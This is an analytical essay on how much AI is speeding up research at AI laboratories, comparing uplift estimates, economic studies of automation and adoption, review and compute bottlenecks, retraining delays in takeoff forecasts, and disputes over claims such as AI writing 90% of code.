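Cotra starts from the estimate that algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens it to between 2 and 3 because of uncertainty about METR's figures. Cotra then assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, which gives each an exponent of 0.5. Speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of 2 to 3 therefore requires a labour uplift of that factor squared, or about 4 to 9.

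The last step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. At the old pace, laboratories made up for this by hiring people and buying chips. At the faster pace, they use up the easy ideas sooner, but their staff and compute grow no faster than before. AI must therefore provide increasing uplift to keep progress at the new rate. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary uplift may be about 10, though it could be substantially higher or lower.

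Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. A team of ten would usually produce less than ten times as much as one researcher, because its members have to divide the work and keep one another informed. Anthropic could probably not have achieved an uplift of 10 by hiring any number of people.

Kwa needs an uplift of only about 3.5 for a doubling. Most of the difference comes from what each of them doubles. Kwa doubles the pace of research with compute held fixed, while Cotra doubles the pace of overall progress, which also depends on training compute. It is possible to get from one figure to the other by changing the assumptions one at a time:

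| Change in the calculation | Uplift needed |
|---|---|
| Kwa: research twice as fast, labour exponent of 0.55 | 3.5 |
| Overall progress twice as fast, so algorithms 2.5 times as fast | 5.3 |
| Labour exponent of 0.5 instead of 0.55 | 6.3 |
| Allowance for ideas that have become harder to find | About 10 |

Greenblatt's own estimate for doubling overall progress is also 5.3. The last change is the largest and the least certain. Kwa and Greenblatt leave it out because they calculate the pace at a single moment, whereas Cotra asks what would keep a laboratory at the faster pace for months. The lower figures are better for judging whether AI has just doubled the pace, while Cotra's is more appropriate for a milestone that requires a sustained doubling.

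Other estimates differ even more. According to Greenblatt, doubling the pace of progress would require an uplift of about 8 in the AI Futures Project's model. In its documentation for Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40, since its staff had reported an uplift of 4. Greenblatt was very sceptical of such a high figure if Anthropic meant the same kind of uplift. With his exponents, a fortyfold uplift would make overall progress about 5.4 times as fast, and even with a labour exponent of 0.3, progress would be about 2.3 times as fast. But Anthropic had not made clear what its survey measured, and the number may not correspond to any quantity in these formulas.

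Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 fits well with the average of 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. This is weak support because the 12 comes from informal polls. Under Greenblatt's formulas, with no allowance for ideas becoming harder to find, an uplift of 12 would make overall progress almost three times as fast, which is at the top of METR's range. So either the staff overestimated their uplift, or ideas have become harder to find, or compute limits research more than Greenblatt assumes.

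### What a task share reveals about pace

The share of tasks that AI does is most informative when it is small, because it then rules out a large speed-up. If AI does tasks that used to take 10% of researchers' time, and the mix of work stays the same, it can speed them up by no more than 11%, so it could not by itself explain why a laboratory had become twice as fast. A large share makes a large speed-up possible but does not guarantee it. By Amdahl's law, AI that does 90% of the work could make researchers up to ten times as fast, but it would not make them any faster if it worked at human speed and took up as much staff time as it saved.

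Supervision can easily cancel much of the speedup from automation. Suppose AI instantly does tasks that used to take 90 hours out of every 100, but for each of those 90 hours, people spend six minutes giving instructions and checking the result. Supervision then adds 9 hours to the 10 hours of work that people still do, so the whole job goes 5.3 times as fast instead of 10 times. Greenblatt thinks it is hard to convert shares of work into uplift, partly because it is unclear how to count the time people spend learning enough about a task to hand it over.

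The share must also refer to the work people did before AI. Using AI's share of today's code in Amdahl's law can greatly overstate the uplift, because that share includes the extra code produced with AI.

The share of research tasks that AI does, even when measured correctly, doesn't account for compute. Suppose AI does all the research work in a laboratory, and this is as useful as making every researcher ten times as fast. The task share is 100%. If experimental compute is unchanged, Greenblatt's formula makes algorithmic progress 3.5 times as fast. If the laboratory moves half of its experimental chips to serving customers, progress is only 2.6 times as fast. To return to 3.5 without those chips, the laboratory would need AI to be as useful as making every researcher about 18 times as fast, though its task share cannot rise above 100%.

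AI could relax this limit by choosing better experiments. On TasteVal, the test of research taste, Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human experts. If that result carried over to a whole laboratory, it would be like having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. Greenblatt's formula predicts that algorithmic progress would then be 1.45 times as fast, even with no increase in coding speed. Choosing experiments takes researchers much less time than writing code, so this improvement would barely change the share of tasks automated when tasks are weighted by working time.

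## Technical feasibility and adoption in the economics of automation

Economists had to separate what machines could do from what employers did with them long before laboratories began to automate AI research. They now distinguish exposure, cost-effectiveness, adoption and productivity. A task is exposed if a machine could do it or greatly speed it up. Automation is cost-effective if the machine would do the task more cheaply than people. Adoption means that firms use the machine, and productivity is how much they produce from given inputs. Exposure is a kind of capability, adoption corresponds to deployment, and a rise in productivity is an effect. Cost-effectiveness comes between exposure and adoption, although some definitions of capability include it by limiting what a system may spend.

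### Exposure and job loss

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that computers put about 47% of American employment at risk. They asked machine-learning experts to judge, from detailed task descriptions, whether the best available equipment could do the work of 70 occupations. They then used an algorithm to identify the features that the automatable jobs shared, such as how much negotiating they involved, and to rate another 632 occupations.

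Many readers took the result as a forecast. For example, 80,000 Hours' *Which careers are most likely to be automated?* describes up to 47% of American jobs as vulnerable "within the next couple of decades". Frey and Osborne made this reading easier by suggesting that the technology might be ready in a decade or two, but they did not estimate how many jobs firms would automate. Osborne and Frey (2018) later wrote in *Automation and the future of work*, "Our study wasn't even a prediction".

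Even Osborne and Frey sometimes blurred the difference between technical feasibility and adoption. Experts had rated waiters' jobs as safe from automation, while the algorithm rated them as at risk. Osborne and Frey considered the algorithm proved right when a chain of restaurants without waiters opened in 2016. The chain shows that a restaurant can operate without waiters, but it is little evidence that most restaurants will.

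*The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2016) gave a much lower estimate. It found that an average of 9% of jobs were automatable across 21 countries, from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. The study allowed for differences between workers in the same occupation. A bookkeeper who spends half the week advising clients, for example, may be hard to replace even if most bookkeepers are not. The 9% figure was another estimate of capability, although it sounded like a forecast of fewer job losses. ZEW, the institute behind the study, described these jobs as "technically automatable" in its press release, *Digitisation Challenges Far Fewer Jobs in the OECD Than Expected*.

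Osborne and Frey objected that the model behind the 9% estimate used workers' sex, education and income. It would rate a female taxi driver with a doctorate as less at risk of automation than a man who had driven for decades, although a self-driving car could replace either. They also expected firms to simplify varied jobs to suit new machines, much as nearly all farms ended up using tractors despite differences in soil and weather.

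The share of jobs counted as automatable also depends on the threshold chosen. A later OECD study found that 14% of jobs in 32 countries had at least a 70% chance of automation, and that another 32% had a chance between 50% and 70%, according to a summary from the Center for Jobs. Lowering the threshold from 70% to 50% would therefore raise the share from 14% to 46%.

The best-known exposure scores for language models come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). They counted a task as exposed if a model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a person needs for it without loss of quality. About 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half.

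Those figures gave half weight to tasks that needed additional software. When human raters considered the models without such software, only 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed. Counting every tool that developers might build around the models raised that share to as much as 49%. The estimates therefore depended more on assumptions about future tools than on the models that existed.

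The 19% is not a forecast of job losses. If a task takes half as long, an employer can cut staff or have the same staff do twice as much. Eloundou and colleagues did not try to separate these outcomes, and they did not predict when firms would adopt the technology.

### The cost of replacing a worker

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) added the question of whether automation would be profitable. They studied computer vision, which lets software interpret images, because its costs were better understood than those of other kinds of AI.

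One of their examples is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking whether ingredients have gone bad makes up about 6% of a baker's job, so automating it would save roughly $14,000 a year in wages. Even the cheapest system the researchers considered costs $165,000 to set up and $122,840 a year to maintain. A bakery would need about 43 bakers for the wages saved to cover the maintenance alone.

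Svanberg and colleagues repeated this comparison across the American economy. They identified 420 vision tasks in the O\*NET database and asked people familiar with each task how accurately a worker had to do it. From the answers they estimated what it would cost to build and run an equally accurate system for five years, including engineering, data, computing and regular retraining. They then compared that cost with what firms of different sizes would pay people for the same work:

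share worth automating = pay for exposed tasks that AI would do more cheaply ÷ pay for all exposed tasks

The result was 23%. Measured by jobs, 36% included at least one exposed vision task, but only 8% included one that was worth automating.

Most of the exposed tasks failed the test because each was a small part of a job and most firms had too few people doing it. A system has a large fixed cost, whereas a firm can pay for exactly as much human labour as it needs. Changing the assumptions about cost and scale makes a large difference, even though every row below assumes that AI is as accurate as the worker it replaces:

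| Assumption | Share of exposed pay worth automating |
|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own system at the estimated cost | 23% |
| The system is also worth twice as much to the firm as the worker | 30% |
| Data and computing are free, and engineering is minimal | 49% |
| One system for each task serves the whole economy | 88% |

The 23% figure is not a reliable estimate for AI today. About 40% of the tasks required higher accuracy than any system in the cost data had reached, so their costs were extrapolated. Language models also need less customising than the vision systems in the study, and their developers sell the same model to millions of users, which removes much of the problem of scale. The comparison still shows that people can keep doing a large share of the work that could feasibly be automated, even when the technology works. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, members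 of the same team predict a disruptive first wave of automation in tasks that are already cost-effective to automate, then a slower one as firms wait for lower costs or new business models.

Some of the same researchers later questioned treating automation as a choice between a person and a machine. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) argues that partial automation is often cheapest, because the last few percentage points of accuracy cost far more than the earlier ones. Suppose a factory pays people $100,000 a year to inspect parts. A $20,000 system can handle four-fifths of the parts, leaving $20,000 of work for people, for a total of $40,000. A system that handles every part costs $150,000. The factory will choose the first system and may keep some inspectors permanently. In their computer vision data, individual firms would find it worthwhile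 to automate work accounting for about 11% of the pay for exposed tasks, mostly through partial automation.

### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

Adoption does not guarantee a productivity gain either. The classic example is the electric motor, which the economic historian Paul David discussed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). According to a retelling by History News Network, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but a careful observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

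In steam-powered factories, a single large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, so owners stacked the floors around it. Buteau, in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, describes how many owners first replaced the engine with one large electric motor, left everything else in place and gained almost nothing. The real gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then build on one floor, remove the overhead shafts and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

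American manufacturing productivity accelerated only after the First World War. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute this to a new kind of factory based on electric power. Some owners had earlier replaced their steam engines with electric motors without redesigning their factories. A survey of adoption would have counted them as electrified years before they became more productive.

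Official statistics can make the delay between adopting a technology and gaining productivity from it look longer than it is. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) point out in *The Productivity J-Curve* that firms adopting a major technology spend heavily on training and redesigning their work. Statisticians count the labour this takes but mostly miss the value of what it creates.

A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. It assigns ten of them to reorganise production, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10%, even though the reorganisation is valuable. The next year all 100 workers return to production and make 115 units. Productivity now appears to have risen by 28%, because the statistics left out the work of reorganising the year before. Plotted over time, measured productivity falls below its true level and later rises above it, forming a rough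 J shape.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the hidden investment from stock-market values, reasoning that investors pay for a firm's know-how as well as its equipment. After adjusting for the hidden investment that accompanied computer hardware and software, they estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. The effects of AI at that time were small but growing.

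The J-curve can too easily excuse a technology that doesn't work, since the technology's supporters can always say that the gains are still coming. Stock prices only partly resolve this problem because they also reflect investors' hopes. The J-curve argument is more convincing when someone can identify the reorganisation and measure what it achieved.

### More code, fewer extra releases

Researchers can now compare exposure with adoption by looking at records of AI use. In early 2025 Kunal Handa and colleagues at Anthropic matched more than four million conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks. They found that in about 36% of occupations, people were using Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. These data come from one company's chatbot, and a conversation about a task is weak evidence that anyone used the answer at work. Adoption is much further along among programmers. *AI Writes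 Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which more than 70% of developers reported using AI every day.

He et al. studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a one-year goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer merged. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and it reached the goal in the tenth month. Changes per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

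AI's contribution to this is less certain. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The gain was only about 12% when a developer first started using the tools, and it grew with use. This fits David's account, except that the delay lasted months. But the models were also improving, and He and colleagues could not separate the effect of that improvement from the benefit of practice.

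The company also had to change how it checked code. The number of changes per reviewer doubled. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The rate at which developers reversed changes stayed flat, so quality did not suddenly collapse, but that measure would miss slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

After a code change is merged, more work remains before a product is finished. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all the tools combined, the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of software releases by 30%.

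The 180% rise in commits includes agents that work without supervision, but the 30% rise in releases does not. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, notes that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for these agents because such agents cannot release software directly. Without them, commits rose by 140%, which is the fairer comparison with the 30% but still much larger.

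Demirer and colleagues attribute it to human work that AI has not sped up, such as reviewing and launching software. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage, which makes the two strong complements. Counting releases misses some of the benefit, since one release can contain more improvements than another. But the researchers also found that in four app marketplaces, total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased, even though more new apps were appearing.

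### AI laboratories as adopters

AI laboratories avoid many of the obstacles that hold back other firms. They don't need a salesperson to persuade them to buy the product, and they can train models on their own code and records without sharing them with a supplier. Their labour is also expensive. If five researchers each cost a laboratory $1 million a year and AI took over 6% of their work, the laboratory would save $300,000 a year, more than enough to pay for the system that was far too expensive for the bakery.

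Li and colleagues' argument for partial automation is weaker for an AI laboratory, which may not have to pay to develop a system separately because it is already building the model for its customers. A factory has to justify the price of extra accuracy by the wages it saves, whereas a laboratory pays for that accuracy in order to sell it and can then use the model in its own research for little more than the cost of running it.

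Adoption has accordingly been fast. Within about a year and a half of Claude Code's release, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's merged code. But developing the models may matter less for fast adoption than having money and motivation. At a company studied by He and colleagues, which does not develop frontier models, the share of code changes labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90% over a similar period.

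Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the strongest case for expecting long delays. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will probably transform society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the slower process by which people and organisations change how they work. Where mistakes have serious consequences, they expect institutions to wait for evidence that a system is reliable, even if it does well on tests.

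Their argument is most persuasive for hospitals, courts and other institutions that answer to the public. It is compatible with fast automation in laboratories, since a few companies could hand most of their research to AI while the rest of the economy took decades to catch up. It also applies to some laboratory work. A mistake in a plotting script wastes a few minutes, but a mistake in a large training run can waste weeks of computing, so a laboratory has good reason to keep people checking training runs long after they stop checking plotting scripts.

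The older lesson applies best to the step from adoption to productivity, because a technology still needs other inputs after it is adopted. Code still needs review, and experiments still need chips, although the need for chips hardly constrains a company writing ordinary business software. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled after an eightfold rise in code per engineer, which resembles the pattern on GitHub.

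However, the numbers from GitHub should not be applied directly to laboratories. Under Kwa's equations, with an elasticity of 0.25, AI would have had to make coding about 270 times as fast to produce Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. The two elasticities describe somewhat different kinds of work, but the result suggests either that Anthropic's staff can make better use of extra code than GitHub developers, or that much of their extra code is worth little.

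Laboratories may also be like the factory owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the belts. Much of their research is organised around people who propose an experiment, wait for it to run and then discuss it. If they reorganised the work around agents, they might get considerably more from the models they already have. The effect of reorganising would be hard to isolate, because laboratories replace their models every few months, and a team that became faster afterwards would probably also be using a better model.

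## The delays between capability, deployment and effect

Even a laboratory that quickly adopts its own models needs time to turn a capable model into faster progress. Staff have to get access to the model and learn to use it. They also have to check its code and secure chips for its experiments, and the resulting methods improve nothing until they are used in a new model. Analysts then need to see several new models before they can tell that the pace has changed. AI can shorten some of these delays much more than others.

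### From a trained model to changed habits

Before researchers can use a newly trained model, the laboratory has to test it for dangerous abilities, set up secure access and find enough chips to run it. Laboratories rarely publish the date training ended, so outsiders can't tell how long this takes. Staff get models before the public does. For example, Anthropic's chart of code per engineer marks internal access to Mythos Preview separately from its release. AI could speed up the testing, but researchers can lose access again after a worrying result, as happened with OpenAI's Astra in August 2026.

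People can start using agents much more within weeks. Before June 2026, agents across OpenAI's research organisation ran for less time in total than its staff worked, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 times as long as staff worked. But learning which work to give agents takes longer than starting more of them. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, most of the gain came only after months of use.

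The delay between deployment and effect depends on how much skill the tool requires and how much of a team's routine has to change, as it did when factories adopted electric motors. Better models can reduce the skill needed. Anthropic reports that engineers can now give Claude a loosely described problem without specifying a method, so they have less to learn about writing instructions. However, a laboratory that replaces its models every few months may never find out how much its staff could have done with any one of them.

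### From finished code to reviewed code

The wait for review depends on how much code arrives, how many people can read it and how much harm a mistake could do. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) reports that daily changes merged into Anthropic's main shared codebase rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. If people spent ten minutes on each change, reading 30,000 a day would take 625 reviewers working eight hours each.

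Other companies have the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, Woodruff (2026) cites support for this from Fiona Chen and James Stratton's Harvard study of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms.

The Claude Code team now has AI do most of its code review. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent with no memory of the work reads the change before anyone proposes merging it. More agents then look for bugs, and others vote on whether each reported bug is real. A classifier decides whether the change needs approval from two people, one or none, though changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. After the merge, Anthropic's employees use the new version before customers do.

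Between June and September, the number of merged changes to Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence that AI can shorten the wait for review without an obvious loss of quality. The saving may be smaller than it looks, because twice as many changes with a 40% lower reversal rate still means 20% more reversals. Automated review also takes time. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one change went through more than fifty rounds of it overnight. A team can also undo a bad change to a coding tool far more easily than a bad change to a large training run, so the result may not apply to the code that matters most for research.

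### From ideas to experiments

The wait for an experiment depends on the supply of chips and how long each experiment runs. Suppose a laboratory has chips for 100 experiments a week and its researchers propose 90. AI then helps them propose 150. The queue grows by 50 experiments a week, and after ten weeks a new proposal waits five weeks. In practice the laboratory would run only the best 100 of every 150 proposals, so the extra ideas would still help. But research would speed up by much less than the 67% rise in proposals.

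Anthropic describes something similar, with staff now producing far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. At OpenAI, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025 in August 2026, so a shortage of chips had not stopped the growth. But The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's computing power had also grown, which makes it hard to tell how much of the rise came from agents.

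AI can't increase the supply of chips in the short run, but it can help reduce the waste of existing ones. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude took about two hours to find the debugging setting that caused the crashes. An engineer would normally have needed two or three days.

AI can also get more out of small experiments. In April 2026 Anthropic published a study of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week closing 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Claude agents closed 97% of it, using about $18,000 of computing. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Epoch AI notes that better ideas can't remove the need to test whether an algorithm works at scale, which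 takes a lot of compute.

### From a better method to a retrained model

A better training method does not improve a model that already exists. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* puts the length of a large training run at about three months, and gw cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs. A method discovered just after a run begins may not be used until the next one.

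The delay is shorter for methods that improve reinforcement learning, because a laboratory can apply them to a model it has already pretrained. dprkay guesses that improvements in pretraining take three to six months longer to show up. They can take much longer if something goes wrong, as happened at OpenAI before Spud.

AI could shorten training runs by making the code more efficient. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic warns against reading this as a speed-up of real training, since the starting code leaves much room for improvement. A laboratory may also prefer to use any gain in efficiency to train a better model instead of shortening the run.

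### From acceleration to a detectable trend

If an index of capability normally rises by 14 points a year, doubling the pace adds only 3.5 points in the first three months. One unusually good model could account for that. Analysts can therefore detect an acceleration sooner when it is larger, when new models appear more often or when tests score them more precisely.

Published estimates of Anthropic's acceleration grew during the autumn of 2026. Mowshowitz recounts that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave at least 1.5 in late September, the card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7, and METR's assessment in November gave 1.9. Well-informed people had expected smaller speed-ups. Greenblatt, for example, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

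Secrecy makes the delay longer for outsiders. The break that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's training loss dates from February 2026, but OpenAI did not publish the figures until November. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted in December that OpenAI's loss had departed from its old trend while two capability indices had not. Someone who followed only the indices would not yet have seen a break. METR tentatively suggests that the measures diverged because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs.

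AI can make each score more precise by running and grading more tests, but it can't supply scores for models that don't exist yet. An earlier indicator would help more. Pretraining loss may be one, since Kaplan notes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be.

### Anthropic from February 2025 to November 2026

Anthropic has published enough for a rough timeline of how capability, deployment and effect followed one another at a real laboratory.

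| Date | Event | Months since the preview | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic releases a preview of Claude Code, when Claude writes a low single-digit share of merged code | 0 | Documented |
| October 2025 | Anthropic's models begin to improve about 1.9 times as fast as before | 8 | Inferred from test scores |
| End of 2025 | Code per engineer reaches 2.5 times its old level | 10 | Documented |
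| March 2026 | Research staff report producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI | 13 | Documented, but the figure is staff opinion |
| May 2026 | Claude writes more than 80% of merged code, in a quarter when code per engineer reaches eight times its old level | 15 | Documented |
| July 2026 | Anthropic's models may have crossed its early warning threshold | 17 | Inferred later by METR |
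| November 2026 | METR publishes its estimate of the acceleration | 21 | Documented |

Company records document both the preview and Claude's reaching an 80% share of merged code 15 months later. The eight-month interval between the preview and the start of the acceleration is inferred, as is any causal link between the two. nostalgebraist's rival explanation is that the acceleration began because Anthropic had started to gain from large-scale training of reasoning models, which would make its timing relative to the preview a coincidence.

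The code figures give some reason to doubt that AI caused most of the early acceleration. Under Kwa's and Greenblatt's formulas, the 2.5-fold code output at the end of 2025 corresponds to a researcher uplift of 1.6, which makes algorithmic progress 1.3 times as fast and overall progress 1.2 times as fast. Training time widens the gap between this estimate and the observed acceleration, because models that appeared in October depended on research from months earlier, when engineers were producing less code. The calculation fits METR's view that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

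The starting date is also uncertain. In dprkay's version of METR's chart, the later slope is 1.63 times the earlier one. Moving the change of slope to ten weeks after the first version of Mythos, to give researchers time to use it, raises that figure only to 1.69. These figures are so close that the scores provide little evidence of when the acceleration began. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently.

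Thirteen months passed between October 2025 and METR's report. The starting date is inferred, but the end date is certain. METR's investigation took only eleven weeks of that time. The private version of Anthropic's August report shows that Anthropic knew sooner than the public did.

### When the order reverses

Daniel Paleka argues in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* that AI can speed up research well before it can replace a researcher. Training a model to have good research ideas is difficult because evidence about which ideas were good is sparse and slow to arrive. But researchers spend much of their day on other tasks, such as turning instructions into code, running experiments, checking for bugs and noticing when a run has gone wrong. Laboratories can train models on these tasks by producing many examples with clear measures of success, or by having models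 imitate what their own researchers type. AI that did only these tasks would shorten the time from an idea to its result, so the people choosing the ideas could learn from more of them.

In May, METR (2026) made the related criticism that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. The later estimates of Anthropic's pace support this criticism, because the company's models still could not replace its researchers. But Paleka's title goes too far, because the parts of research that AI is bad at limit the speed-up, as Amdahl's law describes.

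Laboratories can also hand over work that AI does badly. Many of Anthropic's staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and only reached about the same quality by mid-2026. Yet Claude was already writing much of the company's code by the end of 2025. This can be sensible when the code costs little to produce and someone checks it. But if the flaws take months to appear, the laboratory will record the extra output well before it has to repair the code.

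A third possibility is that AI becomes able to do all the research but adds little speed. Forethought asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That would be 900 times as much thinking, but their answers still suggested that compute for experiments would probably be the bottleneck.

How much limited compute would hold back progress depends on how well labour can substitute for it. With the elasticity of 0.7 used earlier, and the same weights, 900 times the labour would make algorithmic progress 5.5 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.4, progress would be only 1.7 times as fast, and further labour would add almost nothing. The lower value looks too pessimistic if METR is right about Anthropic, because the speed-up METR attributes to AI would already require algorithms to improve about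 twice as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but METR's details on this are redacted.

### Retraining time and the fastest takeoffs

Retraining matters most in forecasts of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Many of these forecasts rest on a loop in which AI improves its own software, which produces better AI, which then makes the next improvement sooner. If training time is left out, each round in the forecast can become almost instantaneous.

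Suppose the research for the next AI model takes 12 months, and each new model halves the time needed for the one after it. Training starts only when the research is finished.

| | No training time | One-month training runs | Three-month training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five models | 23 months | 28 months | 38 months |
| Next five models | 3 weeks | 6 months | 16 months |

Three-month training runs make the first five models take about 1.6 times as long and the next five more than 20 times as long. Retraining therefore slows progress most in scenarios where research has become very fast.

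Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's model did not simulate the training run of the leading AI model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added it, because a laboratory has to train a model before it can benefit from better software. The change made takeoff somewhat slower overall and reduced the chance of a very fast one. Halstead suspected that the simulation still left out other unavoidable delays, and so also gave each simulated takeoff a 25% chance of being assigned a minimum length of six months.

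The table exaggerates the delay, because researchers can keep looking for better methods while a model trains. Forethought's simple model also assumes that the two steps happen one after the other, though Forethought acknowledges that they overlap in practice. Its analysis suggests that runaway progress from software alone would be unlikely to run its course within ten months, but that this becomes much more plausible if training runs have shrunk to a month or less by the time AI can do all the research. Laboratories could also improve a model after pretraining, or make it cheaper to run, without training a new one from scratch. A very fast takeoff would still be possible, but only with those improvements or much shorter training runs.

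## How claims slide from one sense to another

Capability, deployment and effect can be months apart, so evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. People discussing automated research in public tend to ignore this. They read how much code AI writes and conclude that engineers are losing their jobs or that progress has become several times faster. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that AI can't be speeding up research much because it can't replace a researcher.

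### Amodei's forecast about code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". He added that AI might be writing essentially all of it within a year, though programmers would still decide what the software should do and make the main design choices. He based these predictions on what Anthropic was seeing in its own coding work.

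This was a forecast about deployment, but many people heard it as one about jobs. Fore (2025) wrote in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* that it "could kill thousands of jobs in software development". Six months later Amodei complained that people thought the forecast had failed "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers".

Even as a forecast about who writes code, Amodei's prediction was hard to settle, because he had not specified whose code. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* judged it against the whole software industry and found it far from true. The Information, a technology news site, asked Anthropic's chatbot to grade it, and the chatbot gave it an F. In October 2025 Amodei told another chief executive, Marc Benioff, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether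 that meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams, but not uniformly.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated the share at that time from public statements and conversations with employees. The answer depended on what one counted:

| Code counted | AI's estimated share, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Merged code, on a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% |
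| Merged code, across all of Anthropic | About 50% |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that someone runs once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% |

Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code within 3 to 6 months was wrong on the usual measure, merged code across Anthropic. Redwood Research guessed that it would take 9 to 15 months instead. In May 2026, 14 months after the forecast, Anthropic put the share at more than 80%, so it was probably still below 90% eight months after Amodei's latest date. The forecast missed by much less than many people expected. The technology blog Daring Fireball had saved it for a year, hoping to mock it, but its post *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that Amodei had mainly been too glib, since AI may well be writing 90% of lines.

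People also disagree about how much faster engineers would work if AI wrote 90% of their code. Redwood Research guessed that they would be less than twice as productive. A reader of the post replied that anything below fourfold would be surprising, because it would mean the quality of the merged code had fallen a long way. But the code could be good and still add little if engineers would never have bothered to write it by hand. Anthropic's staff also have reasons to use Claude where it doesn't save time, such as learning what it can do and testing the company's product. A 90% share is therefore compatible with a wide range of effects, and reading it as a tenfold speed-up is almost certainly an exaggeration.

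### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set the goal of an automated research intern in October 2025. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached the goal, the job title suggested more than the definition required. The definition did not specify how often the system had to succeed or how much help it could have. People had stepped in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, although the definition included tasks of a few days. A system that needs this much correction can still count as working "under human direction", but many people would not call it automated.

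Most of the evidence OpenAI published with the announcement was about deployment, including how long agents ran and what kinds of work researchers gave them. For example, researchers were posting fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and as far as OpenAI knew, they had not taken them to another channel run by people. This is good evidence that agents had taken over some of the help that colleagues used to give. It doesn't show how reliably agents could do research tasks lasting several days, or how much faster OpenAI's models were improving.

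OpenAI expected the overall pace to lag behind its usage figures, partly because the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

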